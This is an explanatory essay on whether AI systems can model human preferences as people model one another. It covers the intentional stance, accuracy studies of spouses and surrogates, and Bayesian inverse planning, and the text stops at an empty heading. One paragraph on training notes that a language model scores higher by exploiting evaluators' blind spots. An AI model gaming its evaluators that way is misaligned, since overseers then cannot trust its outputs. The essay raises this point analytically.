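# Predicting behaviour from a model of someone's values: whether AI systems can model human preferences as people model one another

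## What it means to predict someone from their values

People often use what they know of someone's values to predict how that person will react to an option, even one the person has never faced. They usually don't notice that this is difficult. Philosophers call this skill folk psychology, and psychologists tend to call it theory of mind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study it because a system that works on people's behalf seems to need some version of it.

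A woman is offered a job at nearly twice her salary, in a city six hours from the town where she and her parents live. People who know her well expect her to turn it down. She has never had an offer like this, so they have no earlier refusals to extrapolate from. They predict her choice from her values, her beliefs and her options, which are to go or to stay. She cares about being near her parents, and also about money and interesting work. She believes that her father's health is failing and that the firm won't let her work from home. A change in one belief can change her choice. If she learns that her parents plan to retire to that same city, her wish to be near them becomes a reason to take the job.

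### Values, beliefs, preferences and utility

A value is something a person cares about, and it gives outcomes a positive or negative weight for them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. By this definition, people have values about things they have never thought about. A belief is what a person thinks is true, or how likely they think it is.

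A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, counts four meanings of the word in ordinary English, and two of them are easy to mix up in the friend's case. She might well enjoy life in the big city more, but she ranks staying first when she weighs everything she thinks relevant. That overall ranking normally decides what she does.

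Preferences about anything complicated depend on beliefs as well as values. Choosing between two sweets may only require liking one of them, but choosing a degree, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, depends on what one expects it to lead to, and so does deciding whether to take the job offer.

A utility function puts a ranking into numbers, so that a more preferred option always gets a higher number. Staying could get 7 and leaving 3, or staying 700 and leaving 3, and both would represent the same ranking. No such function exists for someone whose preferences have gaps or run in a circle. To get numbers that also capture how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, economists ask about gambles between outcomes. Even these numbers leave out the reasons for a preference. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Her utility function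 ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it doesn't show that she wants the vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. Someone who has only the numbers therefore can't work out that she would stop bothering if she turned out to be immune.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the method behind such predictions the intentional stance and compared it with two others. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and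 desires, and predicts that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs.

To fill in a person's beliefs, Dennett assumes that she believes every truth that her experience has made available and that bears on her interests. The friend has read the offer letter, so she knows the salary. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as somebody having misled her. For desires, he starts from a list that nearly everybody shares, such as survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain, and again requires an explanation for anything unusual. He first assumes that the person is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

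Those defaults fit people in general. To predict this friend, we have to adjust them, and much of the evidence for the adjustments is what she says. Dennett considered a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what she wants, but he noticed that putting desires into words pushes people to state them more precisely than they hold them. If the friend once said she would never live more than an hour from her parents, she may well have said "an hour" only because she had to give some number.

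Dennett (1971) observed in *Intentional Systems* that when a prediction fails, people first look for something the person didn't know, or for a goal that matters more to her than they had thought, and only then question her rationality. One surprising choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the friend takes the job, she may have cared about money more than anyone realised, or she may have believed something about her parents' plans that nobody else had heard.

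Dennett claimed that the stance works on people almost all the time, and he supported this with examples rather than measured success rates. In one example, a listener overhears a woman's half of a phone call and gathers that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The listener can now predict that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist would need an enormous amount of information to make the same prediction. But the stance's predictions are coarse, and nobody can use it to forecast a stock trader's exact orders or a politician's exact words. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the stance can't clearly determine what they believe.

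Dennett also applied the intentional stance to thermostats, clams and chess computers, which started a long argument over whether everything predictable this way really has beliefs. In 1971 he put that question aside, because the calculation gives the same result whatever one calls the states. By 1981 he held that being reliably and richly predictable from the stance is all there is to having beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) groups him with philosophers who take beliefs and desires to be useful patterns rather than hidden causes inside the head. This debate concerns the target of the prediction. When an AI system models a person, hardly anyone doubts that the person cares about things, and the open question is what goes on in the predictor.

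### Four achievements that can come apart

"Knowing what someone wants" can mean predicting the average person, predicting a particular person, representing the values behind that person's choices, or acting on those values. A good friend does all four, so people rarely separate them in daily life, but an AI system might do one and fail at another.

Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, asked people in a US survey how likely they would be to choose each of several hypothetical places to live, and used the answers to estimate how much each person valued various features of a place. On average, people put a high value on living near family. Someone who knew only this average and had never met the friend would correctly predict that she stays, but would predict the same of her neighbour, who is eager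 to leave. Respondents varied widely. The median non-monetary cost of moving was $31,000, but nearly a quarter of people had costs above $100,000 and a fifth had costs of zero or less. The moves were hypothetical, which is a reason for some caution, although the respondents who later moved had much lower estimated costs than those who stayed.

Suppose a recruitment firm's software holds ten years of the friend's job applications, none for a job more than an hour from home. The rule "she refuses anything further than an hour away" predicts that she will refuse the new offer, and it will do well for years. But it includes nothing about her parents, who are the reason she stayed. If they move to the distant city, the rule will still predict a refusal, while anyone who knows why she stayed will expect her to start looking at flats there.

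Representing the values behind the choices means having that understanding. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes treating people as agents with preferences in order to predict them from doing so in order to find out what they want and satisfy it. An interpretation that predicts people well may not reveal what they want. Someone can also represent the friend's values correctly and still mispredict her, because he doesn't know that she has misread the offer and thinks she could do the job from home.

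Finally, understanding someone's values doesn't guarantee that you will try to satisfy them. A recruiter on commission may understand exactly how much the friend's parents matter to her. He uses this knowledge to improve his pitch, promising her flights home every weekend when he knows the firm won't provide them. His model of her values is accurate, but he is working against them. In De Font-Reaulx's set-up, the AI forms a representation of a human's values, and its goal of satisfying them is a separate assumption.

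### Where a language model could pick this up

Developers build a language model in stages, and a model of people could form at each one. They first train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, changing the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. People wrote most of that text, much of it about other people who want things, so a network that captures some of the link between what people care about and what they do will predict many passages better. Developers then train the network on human judgements, which evaluators give by comparing pairs of outputs and picking the better one. Commonly, the developer uses those picks to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how likely evaluators are to prefer them, and then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. (Developers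 now also use judgements from other AI models, and automatic checks such as running the code that a model wrote.) Anything that helps to anticipate the evaluators' picks, including knowledge of their blind spots, raises the score. The language model usually encounters a particular user only after training, and can learn about her only from her messages or from stored notes on earlier ones. A network might not form a model of evaluators or users at all, because it might rely instead on shallow cues, such as a general tendency of evaluators to like longer answers.

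### Correlation and variance explained

Researchers usually score predictions about people with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to take a well-paid job far from home, and someone who knows them tries to predict their ratings.

| Person | Answer | Prediction | Squared error of the prediction | Squared error of guessing 3 |
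|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 10 | 10 |

The average answer and the average prediction are both 3. Multiplying each person's difference from the average answer by their prediction's difference from the average prediction, then adding up the products, gives 5. Dividing by 10, which corrects for how spread out the answers and predictions are, gives a correlation of 0.5.

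Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, here 0.25. Variance measures how far the answers spread around their average, and a share of 25% means that the best straight-line rule for turning predictions into answers removes a quarter of the squared error left by guessing 3 for everyone. In this example, the rule moves every prediction halfway towards 3, which reduces the total squared error from 10 to 7.5. Without this adjustment, the predictions do no better than guessing 3 for everyone, as the bottom row of the table shows, even though their correlation with the answers is 0.5.

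A study that pools many different questions and reports one high correlation can also mislead, because it may have measured mostly knowledge of the average person. If the five people are also asked about an equally well-paid job in the same town, they might answer 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A predictor could then guess 3 for everyone on the first question and 8 for everyone on the second. Those guesses are the item means, the average human answers to each question. Across all ten answers they correlate with the truth at 0.87 and explain 76% of the variance, but they contain no information about any individual. To test whether a predictor has information about person A, one has to look at individual deviations, meaning how far each person's answer lies from the item mean.

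### Why it matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, including in situations nobody prepared the systems for. People's behaviour can show only a small part of what they care about, so a system has to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. Statistics solve it in some areas. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band she has never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. This works less well when a choice depends on one person's circumstances, and for unprecedented outcomes, such as a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe, there is no data. The problem also grows with what a system can do. A system that can affect most of a person's life needs to be right about most of what she values, not just her taste in music.

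De Font-Reaulx answers that people want many things because those things serve other things they want, so a predictor can infer one value from another without first observing behaviour. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. The argument seems right, but the scorpion is an easy case. Nearly everyone shares the aversion, so knowledge of the average person is enough. A predictor has to learn that the friend puts her parents above a doubled salary, because this doesn't follow from health or anything else that people have in common. The predictor can then infer how she would respond to offers nobody has made yet, such as a job ten minutes away whose shifts clash with her father's hospital appointments.

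## How people predict one another, and how accurately

Dennett's claim that people can nearly always predict one another rests on examples. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how the mind makes these predictions. Other researchers have measured how often people predict correctly, mostly by testing couples and the relatives of patients, and the scores are lower than one would expect from Dennett's examples.

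### Theory and simulation

Defenders of theory-theory think people predict each other by applying a theory of how minds work. Most people couldn't write this theory down, but it would include generalisations such as "people who want something and believe an act will get it tend to do the act". To predict what the friend with the job offer will do, people fill in her wants and beliefs and work out what follows. Some developmental psychologists add that children develop the theory much as scientists do, by revising it when people surprise them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, even the name "theory of mind" presupposes this account.

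Simulation theorists think that people use their own minds as the model. Someone predicting the friend imagines having a sick father and a letter offering twice his salary, decides what he would do, and predicts that she will do the same. He doesn't need general knowledge of what makes people tick because, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* puts it, "We just do the ticking for them". But he must adjust for obvious differences between himself and her, such as in skill.

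Someone who predicts from a theory errs when the theory is false or he lacks a fact it requires, while someone who simulates can have every fact right and still fail because he has weighed the facts by his own priorities. An ambitious man who imagines himself in the friend's place may well conclude that she will take the job. Simulation also depends on the two minds working alike, which fits Armstrong's claim that people share the same machinery for reading minds. An AI system may not work like a human mind, and unless training has given it something that resembles human decision-making, it would have to learn something closer to a theory.

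A person can use both methods, and simulating someone well probably requires some knowledge of people to decide which facts to imagine.

### Shortcuts that need no values

The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that everyday prediction mostly involves neither method. A review of her book *Do Apes Read Minds?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists four ways of predicting people that she takes from social psychology: from the situation, from oneself, from traits and from stereotypes. She holds that people regularly use these without attributing any beliefs or desires. For example, people expect visitors to a library to keep their voices down, and a waiter to bring the bill when a customer asks. A neighbour who has walked his dog at seven every morning for years will probably do so tomorrow. Traits aren't always shorthand for desires. People expect a stingy man to leave a small tip even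 if he has no wish to be stingy and would deny that he is.

The blog post *Pluralistic Folk Psychology* sets out the view that people developed mind-reading to explain anomalous behaviour. When someone acts out of character, her traits and the usual norms no longer help to predict what she'll do next, so anyone who wants to go on dealing with her needs an explanation of what she is trying to do. If the friend accepts the job, people who had simply thought of her as a homebody will start asking about her parents.

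If Andrews is right, a good record of predicting everyday behaviour is weak evidence that the predictor understands anyone's values, whether the predictor is a husband or the recruitment firm's software.

### Projection

Projection is predicting another person's preference from one's own. People can do it deliberately, but they also do it when they simulate someone and forget to adjust for how that person differs from them.

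Suppose that 70% of people like an option, and someone has to guess whether a stranger likes it. If the guesser likes it himself, he projects "yes" and is right 70% of the time. If he dislikes it, he projects "no" and is right 30% of the time. Averaged over all guessers, that gives

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58% correct. Always guessing the majority answer is right 70% of the time. The whole loss comes from guessers with minority tastes, because the others would have said "yes" anyway.

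With a friend or spouse, projection is right exactly as often as the two people agree. If 70% of people like an option, projection beats the majority answer only when the two agree more than 70% of the time, which requires a correlation above about 0.29 between their answers. If 90% like it, the correlation has to exceed 0.44. If opinion is evenly split, any positive correlation is enough. Projection therefore improves most on the majority answer when the two people are similar and general opinion is divided.

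All of this assumes that the guesser knows what the majority likes. If he doesn't, and has nothing better to go on, his own taste is a decent guess. It is a sample of one, but in the first example it has a 70% chance of matching the majority's.

### What couples know about each other

Most of the older studies reported correlations, and *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) collects several of them. Hoch (1987) asked people to predict attitudes, interests and purchases, and found a correlation of 0.51 for their spouses but only 0.08 for the average American consumer. Swann and Gill (1997) asked about activities such as cleaning a room or going to a bar, and found 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college room-mates. Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) asked spouses about ideas for new products, and found 0.27. Predictions about partners therefore explained between 7% and 32% of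 the variance (the square of the correlation). The lowest figure for partners comes from the task most like the friend's case, in which nobody had yet faced the options, although the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

A correlation of 0.51 could come from knowing what most people like, from having similar tastes, or from knowing something about this particular spouse. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They had 58 couples rate 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchenette designs on a four-point scale, and then guess each other's ratings. They chose fairly obscure items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't answer from memory. Partners guessed the exact rating 40.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing and 39.9% from giving the most common answer for every item.

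| | Partner's guesses | Most common answer in the age group | Guesser's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 younger couples, together about 2 years | 42.2% | 40.6% | 34.6% |
| 20 older couples, together about 41 years | 36.5% | 44.1% | 34.3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the couples, because the researchers calculated the most common answers from the ratings themselves, whereas partners had to guess what was popular. In a second session, participants tried to predict the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex, and the younger ones named the most common answer for only 33.4% of items. They must therefore have known something about their partners in particular to predict them correctly on 42.2% of items. The older participants did better at predicting the average person, at 44.4%, but predicted their partners less accurately than the younger ones did. One likely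 reason is that they too often assumed their partners shared their tastes. On items where the two partners' tastes differed, older people guessed their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger people.

When the targets rated the same items again six to eight weeks later, they gave the same rating only 53.1% of the time. Researchers speak of a test–retest ceiling, because only the stable part of people's answers can be predicted. The ceiling for exact guesses isn't exactly 53%, since a guesser can be right more often than people agree with themselves. If a woman says "yes" on a random 70% of occasions, she will agree with herself 58% of the time, but someone who always guesses "yes" will be right 70% of the time. Still, nobody could have come close to 100%. The partners believed they had got 61.7% right, which is higher than the rate at which the targets agreed with themselves.

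The finding that older couples predict each other's preferences less accurately hasn't held up well. Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2019), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, asked 2,854 people in a representative German panel about common foods such as honey and liquorice. Their guesses of their partners' ratings were off by about one point on a seven-point scale. People in longer relationships did slightly better, with 30 extra years together reducing the error by only 0.15 points. The earlier study used a small sample and unusual dishes, so the larger study deserves more weight.

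Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, gave people feedback about what another person thought of certain products. The predictors used this feedback to adjust how much they projected their own preferences onto that person. But when the other person was familiar, they relied on older, less useful impressions instead of the new information, so familiarity could lower their accuracy.

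Partners do have some specific knowledge of each other's tastes, and Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, found a way to isolate it. In their example, Ann likes 90 of 100 dishes. Betty knows nothing about Ann's particular tastes and picks 60 dishes at random as the ones Ann likes. On average, she correctly identifies 54 likes and 4 dislikes, which is 60% of Ann's likes and 40% of her dislikes. These results could be mistaken for insight, so Pollmann and Scheibehenne divide the number of correct guesses by the number expected from blind guessing at the same rate. Betty's ratio is exactly 1, which means she did no better than chance.

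The researchers then asked 199 newlywed couples which of 12 restaurant dishes their partner would order. Spouses correctly identified 78% of the dishes their partner would order and 62% of those their partner wouldn't. The corrected ratios were 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes, so spouses knew more than which foods are generally popular, especially about dislikes, which were rarer. Pollmann and Scheibehenne compare this to a waitress serving five customers. If four order beer and one orders wine, she only needs to remember who ordered the wine.

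### Relatives who decide for patients

In most US states, when a patient can no longer decide about treatment and hasn't named anyone to do it, doctors turn to the next of kin, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how accurately surrogates, the people who decide for patients, predict those choices. The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than the next of kin,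 and in several studies physicians did worse than either.

Shalowitz and colleagues then built a rule from opinion polls. Most Americans consider a permanent loss of the ability to reason, remember and communicate no better than death, but many want life-saving treatment if there is even a 1% chance of avoiding that state. The rule predicts that a patient wants treatment if the chance is at least 1%, and refuses it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The test gave the rule some leeway, because many scenarios described the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", and the researchers counted a gloomy description as a prediction of refusal and a hopeful one as a prediction of acceptance.

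Relatives and the rule can get the same total score with different abilities. The rule gives one answer per scenario, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority. A daughter may correctly predict that her father wants treatment when most people wouldn't, then lose that advantage over the rule by misjudging him in a scenario where he wants what most people want. The totals don't show how often this happens.

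Relatives can also be right without knowing much about the patient. Lemay, Pruchno and Feild studied the spouses of people with kidney failure in *Accuracy and Bias in Perceptions of Spouses' Life‐Sustaining Medical Treatment Preferences* (2006). The spouses' beliefs about the patient's wishes depended largely on what they themselves wanted for the patient and on what patients typically want. Each bias made the spouses modestly accurate, because many patients do want what their spouses want for them, or what most patients want. Spouses who saw the patient's wishes as matching their own also reported happier marriages, so couples may have little reason to correct this bias.

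Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that talking with patients about their wishes doesn't help surrogates predict them, but later evidence is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) compiles studies in which the median accuracy was 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In its table, a 1998 study of 300 pairs by Sulmasy found better odds of a correct prediction where the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate, but a 2009 study of 2,750 pairs by Moorman found no such benefit. In a study by Volandes (2009), all the relatives who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. There were just 14 pairs, so this is weak evidence, but the result makes sense. The video contained no information about the values of the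 person whose wishes they were predicting, so some relatives may have understood those values well but had the wrong picture of the disease.

As with the films and kitchens, people overestimate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew them rather well or very well. On 11 questions with four possible answers, they got an average of 5.1 exactly right. They correctly said whether their partner considered something important or unimportant on an average of 8.6 questions, but that is an easier test, since more than 90% of respondents said, for example, that being able to communicate was important. People who felt they knew their partner's wishes were more often right.

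### How well values predict behaviour

None of these studies shows that the predictors were reasoning from values. Other researchers have studied how much a person's values reveal about their behaviour. Much of this work uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts what people care about into broad values such as tradition, achievement, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and stimulation (a taste for novelty). Participants rate how important each value is to them, and researchers correlate the ratings with the participants' behaviour.

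Correlations between values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate, and they vary by value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism and power among others, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The result for benevolence is a problem for predicting the friend, whose concern for her parents falls under that value. But a weak correlation across people doesn't show that the value has no effect. Nearly everybody visits a parent in hospital. People who rank benevolence fairly low still go, because others expect it of them. Ratings of benevolence therefore do little to distinguish visitors from non-visitors, even if most visitors go because they care.

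Single acts are especially hard to predict. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* covered everyday behaviours that hadn't been chosen for their connection to values, and found that most correlations between a value and one behaviour were quite weak. Combining many behaviours raised the correlations to between 0.23 and 0.47, with an average of 0.37, or about 14% of the variance. Whether someone goes to church this Sunday depends on the weather and on whether she has a cold, but these chance influences partly cancel out over a year.

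Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value can be related to a behaviour only if the person believes the behaviour expresses it. Two people may care equally about nature, but if one thinks recycling is a sham, only the other will sort the rubbish.

The relation between values and behaviour is stronger for values that a person ranks high. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022), Lee, Bardi and colleagues measured the correlation at different levels of importance instead of calculating one figure for everybody. It rose with the value's importance, even for behaviour under tight practical constraints, such as spending on clothes and shoes. People reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated how well they live up to their ideals. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values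 Predict Behavior?* (2024), Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found the same pattern in Australian adults when they compared values with behaviour one and two years later, including donations to charity.

Rank matters because most choices serve some values at the expense of others. The job offer appeals to the friend's wish for achievement but conflicts with her wish to look after her parents. A neighbour who cares just as much about his parents might still take such a job because he cares about his career even more. A correlation between one value and one behaviour doesn't capture this competition. The modest figures therefore don't limit how well a full account of someone's priorities and beliefs could predict their behaviour, but they do show that a list of someone's broad values is of limited use for predicting what they will do.

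### What "as well as people" means for an AI system

Whether an AI system predicts people "as well as people do" depends heavily on which people and which questions are used for the comparison. Dennett's examples are compatible with the 68% for surrogates because the two concern different kinds of question. Researchers choose questions on which people disagree, which excludes most of the predictions people easily get right in daily life, such as that a patient would not want a scorpion in bed.

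An AI system could also match a spouse's accuracy on such questions without knowing anything about the individual. People know surprisingly little about the average person, as Hoch's correlation of 0.08 suggests, and a system trained on an enormous amount of text might know much more. A fair comparison therefore has to test both on the same people and questions, and report how far each improves on the average answer and how close each gets to the test–retest ceiling. It should also state what information each had, since a spouse has years of shared life and a system might have a two-hour interview.

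Even a system that passed this comparison might not be predicting from values, since spouses often don't either. To test this, researchers would have to change a relevant fact and see whether the prediction changes in the right way for that person. The treatment studies come close because their scenarios vary the patient's chances of recovery, but the rule built from opinion polls also responds to those chances. Patients who differ from the majority are therefore the informative cases. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The useful comparison is between a system and relatives who can identify the patients who would want to be kept alive.

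## The formal account: from values to choices and back

People who predict that the friend will turn down the job combine her values, beliefs and options without doing any arithmetic. Cognitive scientists have expressed this reasoning as two formulas. One gives the probability of each choice based on a person's values and beliefs. The other works backwards from her choices to what she probably values. Programmers can build both into an AI system, and psychologists can compare the results with the inferences people actually make.

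### From values to choices

A forward model is a rule that takes someone's values and beliefs and gives the probability of each choice. It starts from the expected value of every option, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by how likely the person thinks it is, all added together. A perfectly rational person would always take the option with the highest expected value. Since nobody is that reliable, researchers usually assume only that people are more likely to take better options:

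P(option) = exp(β × expected value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × expected value) over all options

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose staying is worth one point more to the friend than leaving. The probability that she stays is 50% if β is 0, 73% if β is 1, and 95% if β is 3. Economists call this the logit model, and AI researchers often describe a person who fits it as Boltzmann-rational.

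The exponential rule is one rationality model, an assumption about how, and how imperfectly, a person turns values into actions. It implies that people often choose options slightly worse than the best by their own values, but rarely choose much worse ones. Only the product of β and the values affects the predictions, so doubling all the friend's values and halving β would leave every prediction the same.

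### From choices back to values

Inverse planning runs a forward model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(values | actions) ∝ P(actions | values) × P(values)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each set of values was before seeing anything. The middle term is the probability, given by the forward model, that someone with those values would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each set of values and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

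De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 90% sure that Ben dislikes anchovies and wants tuna, and thinks there is a 10% chance that he has mixed up the two cans. Whichever fish he wants is worth three points more to him than the other, and β is 1, so he takes the can he thinks contains that fish 95.3% of the time.

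| Possibility | Prior | Chance of taking the anchovies | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tuna, knows which can is which | 0.81 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 18% |
| Wants tuna, has mixed up the cans | 0.09 | 0.953 | 0.086 | 41% |
| Wants anchovies, knows which can is which | 0.09 | 0.953 | 0.086 | 41% |
| Wants anchovies, has mixed up the cans | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.0005 | under 1% |

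The observer is now 59% sure that Ben dislikes anchovies, down from 90%. The two most likely explanations, that Ben made a mistake about the can and that the observer was wrong about his tastes, are equally likely. A stranger who began with no opinion about Ben's tastes would now be 86% sure that he likes anchovies. If the first observer had watched Ben read the label carefully, which rules out a mix-up, she would be 31% sure that he dislikes them.

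The observer can also use the result to predict what Ben will do next. If somebody points out the labels on his next visit, the probability that he takes anchovies is the average of the probabilities for a lover and a hater of anchovies, weighted by how likely he is to be each. That gives 42%, compared with 14% before she saw him pick up the can.

### How closely the formulas match people's inferences

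In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes it had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. If the alien walked round the wall instead of using the gap, people doubted that it was heading for B, but the same detour didn't count against B when the wall was solid.

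The researchers compared the average ratings with several versions of inverse planning. A version in which the alien occasionally changes its goal correlated with the ratings at 0.97, and one in which it keeps a single goal correlated at 0.82. But a crude rule that picks whichever goal the alien has most recently moved towards reached 0.96. The rule and the best version of inverse planning usually agree, so the high correlation is weak evidence that people use inverse planning. The few cases where they disagree are better evidence. In one, the alien had gone round a wall with a gap, and its latest steps led equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning gave a similar answer because it uses the whole path, while the crude rule gave the two goals about equal ratings.

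The alien could see the whole maze, so it could not have a false belief like Ben's. In 2017, Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a model that also covers beliefs. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) cite it in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* as an explanation of how people work out that someone is mistaken.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested a similar idea on preferences. They gave 85 students cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. For about half the students, the options were bags of sweets. The students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing a bag with only X over four bags that each hold a different single sweet is strong evidence of liking X. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with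 one sweet is hardly any evidence, since nearly everyone would rather have four sweets than one.

Bayes' rule gets this right because it compares how likely the choice is for someone who loves X with how likely it is for people in general. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to the students' answers. When they dropped the comparison and ranked the choices only by how likely someone who loves X is to make them, the correlation fell to −0.51.

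The other students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The correlation was lower, at 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another. When the researchers fitted a simpler model to each student separately, a single surface feature of the choices, such as how many options the person had turned down, predicted the rankings of 21 of 39 students better than inverse planning did. Some students may have been using a shortcut.

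The results don't uniquely support the exponential rule either. With sweets, a rule that made choice probabilities proportional to value did almost as well, at 0.96, though it reached only 0.71 with shocks. The evidence better supports the more general assumption that people expect others to choose better options more often, but not always. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants didn't expect others to be perfect maximisers.

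Both studies compared a formula with what people infer on average, and neither measured how often people are right. The second study couldn't have done so, because the students weren't judging anyone's real taste for sweet X. People can therefore make inferences similar to the formula's and still predict their spouses badly, if they start with poor priors or don't know what their spouse believes.

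### Plans that go wrong

The exponential rule treats every mistake as a random lapse in choosing an action, but many mistakes have other causes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people hold false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time, all of which make it harder to infer their preferences. A woman who locks herself out of her house, for example, closed the door without thinking about her keys. She didn't want to be outside, and she probably didn't choose each step at random.

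Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this kind of shortsightedness into the forward model. Their simulated agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent looks ahead for a limited and partly random amount of time, follows the partial plan it has found, then plans again. To infer the agent's goal, the researchers' program keeps many guesses, each pairing a gem with a partial plan. It extends these guesses as the agent moves and gives more weight to those that fit its moves.

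On ten paths, six of which included detours or failure, the program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a program that used the exponential rule. The researchers called this a pilot study, and only eight people took part. In another test, five people pursued goals themselves, so the program's inferences could be checked against their true goals. Three quarters of the way through, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a game where players spelled one of five possible words with blocks.

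Alanqary and colleagues then added to the model slips of the hand and muddled goals, such as spelling "paer" when trying to spell "pear". In one of their mazes, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and can't open the second. As soon as it unlocked the first door, people realised it wanted the red gem. The program with the exponential rule instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach. The new model's correlation with people's average answers was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The exponential rule also did well with the blocks when a planning mistake took only a move or two to undo.

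The red gem example shows a danger for a system that learns what people want from what they do. If someone tries for years to save for a house and fails, a system that allows only for random lapses may infer that she never much wanted one. But each kind of mistake added to the model gives the system another way to explain any action, and there is a proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate values from failures of rationality.

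### Letting a language model do the setting up

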